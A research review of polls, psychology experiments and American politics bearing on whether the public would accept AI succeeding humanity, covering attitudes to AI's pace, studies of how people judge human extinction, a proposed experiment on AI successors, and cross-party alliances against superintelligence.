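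### The speed of development

In every poll, few Americans think AI is moving too slowly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 63 per cent said too quickly, 19 per cent about right and 2 per cent too slowly, while 16 per cent weren't sure. In the Associated Press poll in September, 64 per cent said too fast, 27 per cent about right and 8 per cent too slow. In the 2023 AIMS survey, 49 per cent had said too fast, so opinion has probably hardened, though the wording and samples differed.

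Polls taken within about a year of each other put support for slowing AI development at anywhere from 33 to 72 per cent, depending on the options offered. AI Impacts, a research group, cites an early Public First poll in which 33 per cent wanted to slow AI down, 11 per cent wanted to accelerate it and 39 per cent wanted to continue at about the same pace. Polling for the AI Policy Institute in 2023 found 72 per cent for slowing down and 8 per cent for speeding up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. In Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up*, from January 2024, respondents read an argument for each side before answering, and 47 per cent favoured slowing down, 24 per cent favoured speeding up and 29 per cent took neither side.

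The largest majorities come from questions that make the minority answer sound reckless. In the 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77 per cent wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower, and 23 per cent preferred to move fast and risk mistakes, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025).

Fewer people want to stop AI development than to slow it down. When Quinnipiac offered four options for AI companies, 30 per cent of respondents chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent chose to slow down. In Politico's poll, 48 per cent supported a pause to reduce the risks, 31 per cent supported continuing, and the rest were undecided. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. People can support slowing down without opposing succession.

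### Age, sex, religion and experience of AI

Young adults used to be the least worried about AI. In 2023, 42 per cent of Americans under 30 were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, compared with 61 per cent of those aged 65 and over, according to OODA Loop's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023). Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the figure for under-30s had risen to 55 per cent, about the same as for the oldest group. On some questions, young adults are now more negative than older people. In the ABC poll, 65 per cent of under-30s said AI was bad for society, compared with 53 per cent of people aged 40 and over.

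But polls differ on whether younger or older people are more concerned about the speed of AI development. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports Associated Press figures showing that 70 per cent of under-30s thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 60 per cent of people aged 60 and over. Yet YouGov (2026) found a few months earlier that 28 per cent of under-45s were content with the pace, compared with 18 per cent of older people. Two Fox News polls of registered voters, taken about a month apart, also differed. In *Voters say go slow on AI development*, from December 2025, voters under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to want careful development instead of a race with China. In *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, the over-65s were more likely to say that the use of AI was moving too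 fast. Young people may be more willing to use AI and less interested in beating China, which would explain both Fox News results.

Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* finds that 53 per cent of voters aged 25 to 29 would hand most policy decisions to AI, compared with 27 per cent of those aged 35 to 39. If this and the polls on young people's worries are both right, many people in their twenties distrust AI but would still prefer it to Congress.

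Differences between men and women are more consistent. Women were more cautious than men in both Fox polls. In Rasmussen's sample, 37 per cent of women supported AI lawmaking, compared with 46 per cent of men. Zhang (2019) found that men, people with high incomes and people with experience in technology were more supportive of building high-level machine intelligence.

Rasmussen also has the only figures here on religion, and they show surprisingly high support among believers. Among voters who called religion very important in their daily lives, 54 per cent supported giving AI most policy decisions, compared with 22 per cent of those who called it not at all important and 19 per cent of atheists. Religious voters may trust politicians less, but careless answering could produce the same pattern. "Very important" and "strongly support" both come first in their lists, so anyone who always clicked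 the first answer would appear devout and in favour of rule by AI. Support was also unusually high among people who said yes when asked if they had dated someone from an app in the past year (59 per cent) and among the 86 respondents in the first education category, those without a high-school diploma (70 per cent). Youth could also explain some of this. Until another pollster repeats the question, the figures are a weak basis for any claim about religion.

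Familiarity with technology doesn't seem to remove the fear of it. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* found that 43 per cent of people who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 41 per cent of all Americans. They were also more likely to say they were not concerned (51 per cent against 45), mainly because fewer were unsure. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), about a quarter of adults used chatbots daily and use had risen substantially since 2024, but more people still expected AI to harm society than to help it.

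### Other countries

Americans are more pessimistic about AI than people in most other countries. In 34 of the 37 countries where Gallup polled, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones (Chalfant 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). People in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future, a pattern Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). Because this pattern comes from comparing countries, it doesn't show that using AI makes people afraid. Wealthy countries also have more office workers whose jobs AI might take, which could explain some of the fear.

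Europeans seem to be somewhere in between. *ИИ не завоевал доверия людей, а его создатели — тем более* (2026), published by the Latvian news site bb.lv, summarises a survey by the polling company Verian for the European Commission. In the survey, 55 per cent of EU citizens expected AI to have a positive effect on daily life over the next twenty years and 35 per cent expected a negative one, but 84 per cent thought that robots and AI needed careful regulation. Most Europeans therefore appear to want both the benefits of AI and firm human rules for it. People who were positive about AI in Gallup's survey could easily hold the same view, so enthusiasm for AI in other countries is not evidence that people there would accept an AI successor.

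### What 14,866 volunteers can't tell us

A survey that accompanied Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* comes closest to asking the public directly about succession. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) asked people whether they wanted superintelligence, who should be in control if it arrived, and which of twelve possible futures they preferred. It reports answers from the first 14,866 participants.

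The large sample doesn't make the survey representative, because anyone could take part and the people who did were those interested enough to find it. If 10 per cent of the public wanted superintelligence and were five times as likely as everyone else to fill in a survey about it, they would make up 36 per cent of the answers. With 14,866 randomly chosen people, the usual margin of error would be less than one percentage point, but collecting more volunteers of the same kind would not remove this bias.

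Commercial panels are better, since members usually join to take surveys on many subjects and researchers can balance the sample by age, sex and income, but they still consist of people who signed up. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, excluded all such polls and used only five whose participants had been picked at random. He cites, as a warning, an opt-in poll in which 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3 per cent agreed. The AIMS figures come from commercial panels, though Anthis and colleagues removed anyone who failed an attention check.

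Question wording affects poll results even when respondents are randomly selected. In all five of Roser's polls, negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones, but the share of positive answers varied widely. Only 9 per cent of Pew's respondents were more excited than concerned, while 37 per cent chose the middle answer, that they felt both equally. The ABC poll in effect made people choose, and 42 per cent called AI good for society. A campaigner and an AI company could each quote one of these figures accurately and give opposite impressions.

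Headlines can distort a poll's result even when the question was fair. A 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute asked whether regulation should aim to delay superintelligence, which is very different from preventing it, but PC Gamer's headline was *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*.

Some people will agree to almost anything, which would also distort a direct poll on AI successors. AI Impacts lists three surveys in which 6, 10 and 22 per cent of respondents said that AI was already smarter than humans, and suggests that nonsense answers may be especially common in surveys about AI. If 1 per cent of the public wanted AI to replace humanity and another 4 per cent ticked the box carelessly, a pollster would report 5 per cent. Asking the question twice in opposite forms would catch many of the careless answers, because a person who agrees both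 that AI should replace humans and that it never should hasn't expressed a view.

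## Experiments on how people judge human extinction

People who say human extinction would be bad may be thinking of the deaths, the end of the species, or the loss of everything people could have gone on to do. An AI successor might make up for some of these losses but not others. Psychologists have tried to separate these concerns by giving randomly assigned groups slightly different versions of a story and comparing their answers. No published experiment seems to have included a version in which AI flourishes after humans are gone, so the results are only indirect evidence of how people view succession.

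### Parfit's comparison

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everybody. Each is clearly worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which difference is greater, the one between peace and the first war or the one between the two wars. He expected most people to choose the first difference, but he chose the second. According to the magazine The Psychologist, his reason was that even a tiny fraction of humanity could carry civilisation on for millions of years.

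Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this comparison in a series of experiments with about 2,500 people. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", because peace has pleasant associations, and didn't say what the catastrophe was. They also lowered the smaller death toll to 80 per cent to make it more plausible that humanity could recover. Participants ranked the three outcomes from best to worst. Those who put no catastrophe first and 100 per cent deaths last then said which difference was greater. The researchers counted those who chose the difference between 80 and 100 per cent as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

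People who don't find extinction uniquely bad may still dread it. Suppose a woman rates how bad the two catastrophes are out of 100, and gives 80 to the one with survivors and 100 to extinction. Her neighbour gives them 20 and 100. They agree about how bad extinction is, but only the neighbour finds it uniquely bad, because he thinks most of the harm comes from losing the last survivors. In a preliminary survey of 183 Americans, 78 per cent called extinction bad, and when asked how strongly they felt that it needed to be prevented, their average answer was 6 out of 7.

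### What changes the answers

Schubert and colleagues gave 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States one of five versions of the story. The table shows the percentage in each group who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version of the story | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of people | 23% | 19% |
| It kills 80% or 100% of zebras | 44% | 35% |
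| It leaves 80% or 100% of people unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, and participants are reminded of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, but if any survive, humanity eventually reaches utopia | 77% | 67% |

In the basic version, most participants seem to have been thinking of the victims, and a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people already causes most of the deaths that extinction would. The zebra and sterilisation versions were meant to make the immediate harm less prominent. Sterilisation kills nobody, so the main loss between 80 and 100 per cent is future generations. Twice as many British participants judged this to be the greater difference as in the basic version. Among Americans the increase was only ten percentage points, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Sterilisation may still have had an effect there,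 but probably a smaller one than in Britain.

The sterilisation version comes closest to the peaceful extinction that Derek Shiller recommends, but the people in it don't choose to be childless, and they leave no artificial minds behind.

The other two versions drew attention to the future. One reminded participants that humanity could recover from a partial catastrophe and go on to a long future, but would have no future if everyone died. This alone raised the British figure from 23 to 50 per cent. The utopian version added that the future would be better than today "in every conceivable way", with no war, crime or depression. Among 196 Oxford students, it raised the figure from 37 to 77 per cent. So people care how good the future will be, though many don't think about it until someone mentions it.

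Schubert and colleagues also recruited 71 people, mostly through effective altruist channels, who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Even without such a prompt, in the basic version, 24 of the 28 who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad. This doesn't show that they would all oppose succession, since some may object only to what Torres calls final extinction and be content for AI to succeed humanity.

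All these percentages exclude participants who ranked the outcomes in an unexpected order. In the British control group, 44 out of 257 did so. Including them would lower the basic figure from 23 to 19 per cent and the utopian figure from 77 to 67, so the main finding would still hold. But the exclusion matters more for the study of succession, because anyone who thought human extinction was the best outcome never reached the second question. Some of the 44 may have held that view, while others may have misread the instructions or thought that the survivors of such a catastrophe would be worse off than the dead.

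### How many people call extinction good

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States and China whether extinction within the next hundred years would be good, bad or neither.

| Sample | Bad | Neither | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 185 Americans, 2022 | 68.6% | 24.9% | 6.5% |
| 143 Chinese, 2023 | 69.9% | 21.0% | 9.1% |
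| 251 Americans, 2024 | 66.1% | 27.1% | 6.8% |

The results look similar in the two countries. Only 12, 13 and 17 people in the three samples called extinction good, so the slightly higher Chinese percentage could easily be due to chance. All three samples came from online panels, and none is a reliable guide to its country's whole population.

These figures are a poor measure of how common successionism is among the public. They are similar to Andrew Critch's guesses that 5 or 10 per cent of AI professionals would accept extinction, but that doesn't show that successionism is as common among the public as in the industry. People can call extinction good because they think it would help other animals or that most human lives contain too much suffering, and a few may have clicked carelessly. A successionist might also have answered "bad". The question in the 2024 survey defined extinction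 as meaning that "no human being will ever live anymore" and didn't mention what else might be alive, so someone who pictured an empty planet could have called extinction bad while being happy to leave the planet to AI.

More people answered "neither," and their views on succession are even harder to guess. Some may have thought that nobody would be left to mind. Others may have been unsure but had no separate option to say so.

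Most participants assumed that extinction would come through a catastrophe that caused great suffering and killed everyone alive, although they were about evenly split on whether it would be sudden or gradual. The two-thirds who called extinction bad were therefore mostly judging such a catastrophe. Participants thought painless extinction would be less bad, but on average still bad. This is the best evidence in either paper that most people would object even to a peaceful end, though again nobody told participants that anything would follow extinction.

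### Two attempts to make prevention a higher priority

In the 2022 American sample, 63 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's highest priority. But when the 2024 sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American in 2022 put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent and said that the chance would have to reach 30 per cent for preventing extinction to become the top priority. In China the medians were 15 and 40 per cent.

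Coleman and colleagues then tried to change these priorities in two experiments. In the first, with 1,000 Americans, half the participants began by considering a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people. They said how likely it would have to be before preventing it became the top priority, and then answered the same question about a risk to the whole world. This order was meant to help people see that billions of deaths called for a lower threshold than a million. The median threshold for human extinction was 9.5 per cent in this group, compared with 20 per cent among those who answered only the second question.

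But the lower threshold made no clear difference to how they would divide limited resources. On a scale from −3 (strongly favouring issues such as health care) to +3 (strongly favouring preventing extinction), the two groups averaged 0.64 and 0.54, a gap small enough to be chance.

The second experiment gave some of its 568 participants ten to fifteen minutes of training in expected value, which means multiplying the size of a possible harm by its probability. One exercise described a volcanic eruption that was unlikely but could kill enough people to be worth preparing for. Most learnt the method, with 85 per cent getting at least two of three practice problems right. Their priorities were almost the same as those of people without the training, at −0.69 compared with −0.68. The training also lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12 to 5 per cent, which gave them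 less reason to make preventing it the top priority.

Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed, but their data give some reason to doubt this. The untrained groups in the two experiments came from the same online platform two months apart and used the same scale, but their averages were 0.54 and −0.68. Participants in the first experiment had just read about a risk that would certainly kill everyone in the world if it happened, which may have made extinction more vivid. Some difference in the wording, question order or participants affected the answers far more than either lesson did.

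The welfare argument for replacing humanity also multiplies probabilities by enormous numbers, and it may leave people just as unmoved. Similarly, in another study, summarised by the Center for Reducing Suffering, participants generally preferred a happy civilisation of 10,000 people to one of 1,000, but this preference weakened when the numbers ran into millions and billions. Still, choosing how to spend public money is a different task from judging who should inherit the Earth, and an argument could persuade people in one case but not the other.

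### What a successor could make up for

Coleman and colleagues also asked why extinction would be bad. The reasons people most strongly endorsed were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who died. An AI successor that continued human science and scholarship could preserve much of the progress. If humans died out gradually and comfortably, there might be little pain. Whether the duty to future generations would be met depends on whether AIs count as a future generation.

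The utopian story doesn't show whether participants valued humans in particular, because it combined several losses. Participants read that if everyone died, no humans would ever live again and "all of human knowledge and culture will be lost forever". An AI successor might keep the knowledge, continue the culture and be happier than we are. A successionist could therefore argue that the 77 per cent cared about a flourishing civilisation, whoever its members were. An opponent could answer that every flourishing person in the story was human, and that participants wanted to save a human civilisation.

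Some evidence suggests that people value humanity's survival for more than the happiness it contains. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked participants to choose between a million people at a time for 300,000 years and a billion people at a time for 300 years. The total number of people and their happiness were the same, so someone who cared only about total welfare would have been indifferent, but participants preferred the longer history. Both histories were human, so we can't tell whether participants wanted humans to last or would have been satisfied with any civilisation that remembered humanity.

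The answers about zebras may be a better clue. Zebras have no science or literature to lose, yet 44 per cent of British participants thought losing the last fifth of them was worse than losing the first four-fifths. Presumably many of these people wanted there to be zebras, and wouldn't have felt much better if another contented species had replaced them. If they feel the same way about their own species, a happy AI successor would not console them. G. A. Cohen defended this attitude.

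### An experiment that would test succession directly

Torres invited philosophers to take a survey of about 50 questions on the ethics of extinction. The announcement raised the possibility that a new human species might replace us, or that extinction might be entirely voluntary. The organisers don't seem to have published the results. In the comments on Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction*, one reader complained that a statement in the survey, that a world without humanity would be good, could mean either that such a world would be better than nothing or that it would be better than a world with people in it.

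Parfit's method avoids this problem by asking people to compare outcomes, and researchers could adapt it to succession. In the first outcome, humans flourish for a very long time. In the second, humans die out and an AI civilisation flourishes for just as long. In the third, humans die out and nothing intelligent follows. Participants would rank all three and say which difference was greater. Those who saw the greater loss between the first and second outcomes would be mainly concerned with keeping humans, while those who saw it between the second and third would be mainly concerned that some intelligent civilisation continues. Researchers should ask everyone the follow-up question, adjusted to each person's ranking, because Schubert and colleagues' procedure would have excluded the successionists, who rank the AI civilisation first.

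The second outcome would come in eight versions, made by combining three features:

- The AIs are conscious, or they feel nothing.
- They are much like us, with friendships, jokes and quarrels, or they form a single system with no recognisable social life.
- Every adult human has agreed to the replacement, or the companies that built the AI have gone ahead without asking.

Humans would have to die out in the same way in every version, because the sterilisation results suggest that people judge killing differently from childlessness. For example, a treatment could end human fertility, with the last generation living out comfortable lives. In half the versions, people would have accepted the treatment, and in the other half, the companies would have released it secretly. The third outcome would use whichever method the participant had read about in the second.

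With 2,000 participants, each version would have only 250 readers, but the researchers could compare all 1,000 people who read about consent with the 1,000 who didn't. If 30 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second put AI ahead of humans, the ten-point difference would have a margin of error of about four points. The researchers could use the same participants for the comparisons of consciousness and likeness.

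Consciousness would be the hardest feature to vary, because people don't believe it when they are told that an AI has it. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (Caviola, 2025) describes a study in which participants imagined a video call in 2200 with a warm, friendly colleague called Emma. They then learnt that Emma was an AI and that experts unanimously agreed she had real feelings, but 70 per cent still credited an ant with more sentience. It made little difference if they had known Emma for a year, or if she had a lifelike body or an exact copy of a human brain. Participants in the new experiment who rejected a "conscious" successor might therefore be rejecting one they believed was not conscious.

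*Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, which covers five experiments with 3,455 people, suggests one way around this. Participants' ratings rose most when the AI had gradually developed from a human and kept that person's memories, much as in Hans Moravec's imagined operation. But people might also see such a successor as a surviving human, so the researchers would not know which feature had changed people's minds.

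It would be better to ask participants afterwards whether they believed the AIs were conscious. Comparing believers with doubters would be misleading, since people who believe in conscious machines may have liked AI more to begin with. Researchers could instead measure how much the story changes both beliefs and preferences. Suppose 40 per cent of participants believe the AIs are conscious when the story says they are, and 10 per cent do when it says they are not. Suppose also that 15 per cent of the first group and 9 per cent of the second prefer the AI future. The story has then changed the beliefs of 30 per cent of people and the preferences of 6 per cent. Dividing 6 by 30 gives an effect of 20 percentage points among those whose beliefs changed, provided the story affects preferences only through belief. Without this step, the researchers would see a difference of six points and might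 conclude that consciousness hardly matters.

Likeness to humans might not make a successor more welcome. In *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025) showed people photographs of humans and told some of them that the person was an advanced robot. Participants felt less comfortable about interacting with the "robots", though the pictures were the same. In a later study, describing such robots as capable of consciousness made people more comfortable but left them worried about what would still make humans distinctive. An AI almost exactly like us might therefore seem more of a rival than a strange one would. Researchers could use a similar method in extinction experiments by adding a version in which the successors are genetically altered humans, described in exactly the same words as the humanlike AIs. If people accepted the altered humans but refused the AIs, they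 would be objecting to what the successors were made of or where they came from.

A conjoint experiment, in which participants repeatedly choose between two options that vary at random, could test many more features. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most* (2024) used this method to study moral consideration for AIs. One feature could be whether a virus was about to wipe out humanity anyway, the kind of emergency in which Lavazza and Vilaça would allow artificial successors. The options would have to include human survival, because otherwise someone who opposed every successor would still appear to favour one.

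The researchers should also ask about religion. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality* found that people who believed in an afterlife were more likely to condemn mind uploading. This seems to conflict with Rasmussen's finding that religious voters were unusually willing to let AI make government policy, unless believers object to putting a soul in a machine but not to being governed by one. A Japanese sample would be a useful comparison because, according to Caviola, people in Japan are more inclined to attribute souls to things that aren't alive.

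## How the disagreement cuts across left and right

Years before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, a few writers predicted a political divide over what should come after humanity, one that would not match the divide between left and right. Three of their forecasts are specific enough to compare with recent American politics.

### Three forecasts

James Hughes, a sociologist who ran the World Transhumanist Association, argued in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) that politics was about to gain a third axis, in addition to an economic one (taxes, unions and welfare) and a cultural one (religion, sex, race and nation). Someone's position on one of the existing axes is a poor guide to their position on the other. A libertarian, for example, can oppose both high taxes and censorship. Hughes had already called the third axis "biopolitics" in *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0* (2002). It ran from transhumanists, who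 thought that any intelligent being could be a person with rights, to "bio-Luddites", who thought that only humans could.

Hughes had seen left and right join forces against cloning. In March 2002 the activist Jeremy Rifkin circulated a petition that implicitly supported a Republican-backed bill to criminalise medical research on embryos. More than a hundred bioethicists and progressive activists signed it. Supporters of the research contacted the signatories and found that many had not known what they were endorsing. Hughes still took the episode as a sign of the new axis, but it is also a reason to be careful with petitions that have surprising signatories.

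In *Technoprogressive Biopolitics of Human Enhancement* (2009), Hughes again expected allies on economic or cultural issues to disagree on biopolitics. If he was right, how people vote should be a poor predictor of their views on superintelligence. *Trans-Human Expressway*, a libertarian review of his book in Reason, went further and predicted that transhumanists and their opponents would become the two main sides in politics.

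Steve Fuller, a sociologist at the University of Warwick, said in the Breakthrough Institute's *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part One* that he expected a new political axis to replace left and right. He described the left as an uneasy alliance between technocrats, who want to direct progress from the top, and communitarians, who want to build from the bottom up. He saw the right as an equally uneasy alliance between libertarians and traditionalists. Fuller thought technocrats and libertarians would join forces as "up-wingers", who see risk as an opportunity and are happy for humans to redesign themselves. Communitarians and traditionalists would become "down-wingers", who want people to live within natural limits. If so, both American parties should split, and each faction should start voting with its new allies from the other party. But he expected elections to lag behind, because progressive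 technocrats still depended on the unions.

Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher who worked on artificial brains in China, predicted in *What If AI Succeeds?* (1989) that the main issue in twenty-first-century politics would be who or what should be the dominant species. He describes the opposing camps in *The Artilect War*. "Cosmists" want to build godlike machines, which he calls artilects, and "Terrans" want to stop them. "Cyborgs" hope to become artilects by adding machinery to their own brains, but Terrans would treat them as Cosmists.

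De Garis expected robots to become cleverer every year until the public panicked. Political parties would form around the question, and then people would assassinate the heads of AI companies and burn down robot factories. The Terrans would know they could win only before the artilects arrived, so they would strike first, reasoning that it was better to kill a few million Cosmists than to lose billions of humans. The Cosmists would be ready, and billions would die in the war.

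This forecast implies that two large parties will eventually form, one for godlike machines and one against. De Garis thought the sides would be evenly matched because he used to ask his lecture audiences whether humanity should build such machines despite the danger, and usually between 40 and 60 per cent said yes. But people who attend a lecture on godlike machines are probably much keener on them than people who don't.

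### How the parties' voters differ

A disagreement can cut across parties even if one party worries more on average. In the Associated Press poll of September 2026, about three-quarters of Democrats but about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times. At those rates, a randomly chosen Democrat and Republican would have about a 50 per cent chance of disagreeing on the question. Two Republicans would also have about a 50 per cent chance, and two Democrats about 38 per cent. On a party-line issue, with 90 per cent of one party in favour and 10 per cent of the other, the chance would be 82 per cent for voters from different parties and 18 per cent for voters from the same party.

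Republicans disagree with each other about the speed of AI as much as they disagree with Democrats. This partly supports Hughes's original forecast, but a gap of about 25 points between the parties means that party still matters.

The parties differ less in their opinions of AI companies. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* reports a late-2025 poll of 2,257 likely voters for Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group. The table compares the poll's results with those of the Associated Press.

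| Opinion | Poll | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | Associated Press | about 75% | about 50% |
| Large technology companies have too much influence over AI policy | Demand Progress | 81% | 74% |
| AI companies will give safety enough priority | Demand Progress | 8% | 18% |

Most Democrats and Republicans in the Associated Press poll also agreed that the government should keep AI under human control and protect workers. They differed more on other priorities, with Republicans more concerned about economic growth and competing with China, and Democrats about the environment.

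Polls on superintelligence are harder to use because the best-known figures are national totals, which don't show whether the parties agree. For example, 64 per cent of Americans would reject superhuman AI outright or require proof that people could control it. That could mean 64 per cent of each party. If the parties were the same size and everyone belonged to one, it could also mean 80 per cent of Democrats and 48 per cent of Republicans, which would be a partisan gap with Republicans almost evenly divided.

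In *Technopolitics is Not Beyond Left and Right After All* (2020), Hughes changed his mind about the third axis. He thought it still described intellectuals, but that among voters it had become part of the culture war. Progressives now championed science, while conservatives had turned against universities and experts. Educated people were also more optimistic about technology, so he expected this optimism to go with progressive views.

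The parties have since split the opposite way on AI. In Fox News' *How do voters feel about AI?*, a November 2025 poll, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call AI good for their jobs, their daily lives and society. But Hughes was right about education, as voters with a degree were at least ten points more positive on every measure than those without one.

The reversal may partly reflect who is president. Donald Trump has resisted slowing AI because he fears China would gain an advantage, and two-thirds of Americans disapprove of how he handles AI. In Fox News' December 2025 poll, the share of voters who were extremely or very worried about AI had risen by 7 points in two years, but by 10 among Democrats and 13 among liberals. If some Democrats dislike AI partly because Trump supports it, they might view it more favorably under a Democratic president with friends in the industry.

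### A lopsided vote and an election

On 1 July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. Only Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, voted to keep it. The senators were less united than the margin suggests, since Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed the moratorium, joined the other side once it was clear he would lose. House Republicans had already passed their own version of the moratorium, and one of them, Michael Baumgartner, introduced a bill for a new temporary one that September.

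The vote doesn't show a cross-cutting division either, because nearly every senator in both parties voted the same way. It also had little to do with succession, since the senators were deciding whether states could make their own rules. A senator who wanted to protect children from chatbots could vote the same way as one who disliked the federal government overruling states. A defender of states' rights might later oppose a national ban on superintelligence for much the same reason.

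Democrats were also divided, between voters and leaders. In the Demand Progress poll, 56 per cent of Democrats wanted their leaders in Congress to fight Republican attempts to block state AI laws. But that week Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, avoided taking a position, saying that the matter hadn't reached the leadership yet.

In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. But AI doesn't seem to have decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026). How the campaign groups fared is therefore better evidence of voters' views on AI than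 the Democratic victory is. Transformer found that groups funded by the AI industry did poorly and groups campaigning for safety did well.

Candidates stayed in their parties and took up many of the same complaints, whereas Fuller had forecast that technocratic Democrats and libertarian Republicans would leave to run together. Nobody needed a Terran party, because Democrats and Republicans could both promise to stand up to AI companies. The New Atlantis once dismissed transhumanism as too academic for American politics, pointing to the "wacky" presidential campaign of the transhumanist Zoltan Istvan. That still seems true of transhumanism, even though AI has become an ordinary election issue.

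### Allies with different grievances

The best-known alliance against superintelligence launched on 22 October 2025, as O'Brien (2025) reported in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which its members signed, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported it. The institute later counted 71,390 signatures.

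Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed alongside Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Other signatories included Mike Mullen, the most senior US military officer under both George W. Bush and Obama, and the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim. The organisers hoped that Bannon and Beck would appeal to Trump's supporters, according to CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban*. Because the organisers put the list together to look bipartisan, we can't use it to judge how common these views are in either party. But it does show that well-known people on both sides cared enough about superintelligence to sign with political opponents.

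Many of the signatories are not down-wingers. Steve Wozniak co-founded Apple, and Moore told the Future of Life Institute that people should rapidly develop powerful AI tools to cure diseases. Signatories can be enthusiastic about medical AI and still think superintelligence is a terrible idea, and Fuller's single axis can't represent that combination of views.

Fuller's axis also doesn't separate people well by their views on succession. In *The Clash Between Technology & Ecology*, Gardels discusses the writer Dan Zimmer, who sees a split between technologists and environmentalists within both Trump's movement and the left. Zimmer adds that the most extreme people on both sides are impatient for humanity to give way to something greater. An ecologist who wants humans to disappear for the sake of other species and a technologist who wants AI to take over are at opposite ends of Fuller's axis,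 but both would accept human extinction. Someone who wants humans to survive and stay in control could be anywhere between them.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, has an even broader list of supporters, including the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which belongs to the largest American union federation, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Arizona Green Party. The declaration warns in its preamble of an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity, a description that covers many transhumanists as well as successionists. However, most of the declaration's 33 principles are about other issues, such as monopolies, children, privacy and companies' liability for the harm they cause.

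Jasmine Sun, the journalist Qureshi interviewed, describes four groups in the backlash against AI: unions worried about jobs, social conservatives alarmed by AI companions, environmentalists fighting data centres, and advocates of states' rights who object to federal laws that override state ones. Only the social conservatives are objecting to something like replacement, and even they are mostly worried about chatbots replacing friends and partners, not about AI succeeding humanity.

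An AI company could try to satisfy each group separately and still build a superintelligence that nobody could control. Sun recalls that when factories automated in the twentieth century, managers agreed with union leaders to tie wage rises to higher productivity. A similar deal might satisfy many workers today, although most office workers have no union to negotiate for them. The company could also power its data centres with clean energy, keep its AI companions away from children and accept state regulation.

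But the alliance may be stronger than this suggests. Sun thinks the anger comes mainly from distrust of concentrated corporate power, which all four groups can share. The groups may also care about human control for its own sake, as most voters say they do, and may have joined the alliance because of whichever issue affected them first.

### The technology right and the religious right

The clearest split within a party is among Republicans. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of stirring up fear to get regulations that suited it. That same month, Bannon and Beck signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. All three supported Trump, but Sacks saw AI as an American industry to defend, while Bannon and Beck saw it as a threat to humanity.

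Some religious conservatives reject both AI enthusiasts and AI safety advocates. Blaze Media's *The laws freaked-out AI founders want won't save us from tech slavery* (2025) argues that reason, rights and philosophy are no longer enough to justify human authority over machines, and that only the Christian belief that God made the human form sacred can justify it. It concludes that people without that belief can't be trusted to control the technology by law, least of all through the worldwide restrictions that many safety advocates want. Beck founded Blaze Media but does not seem to agree with it on the remedy.

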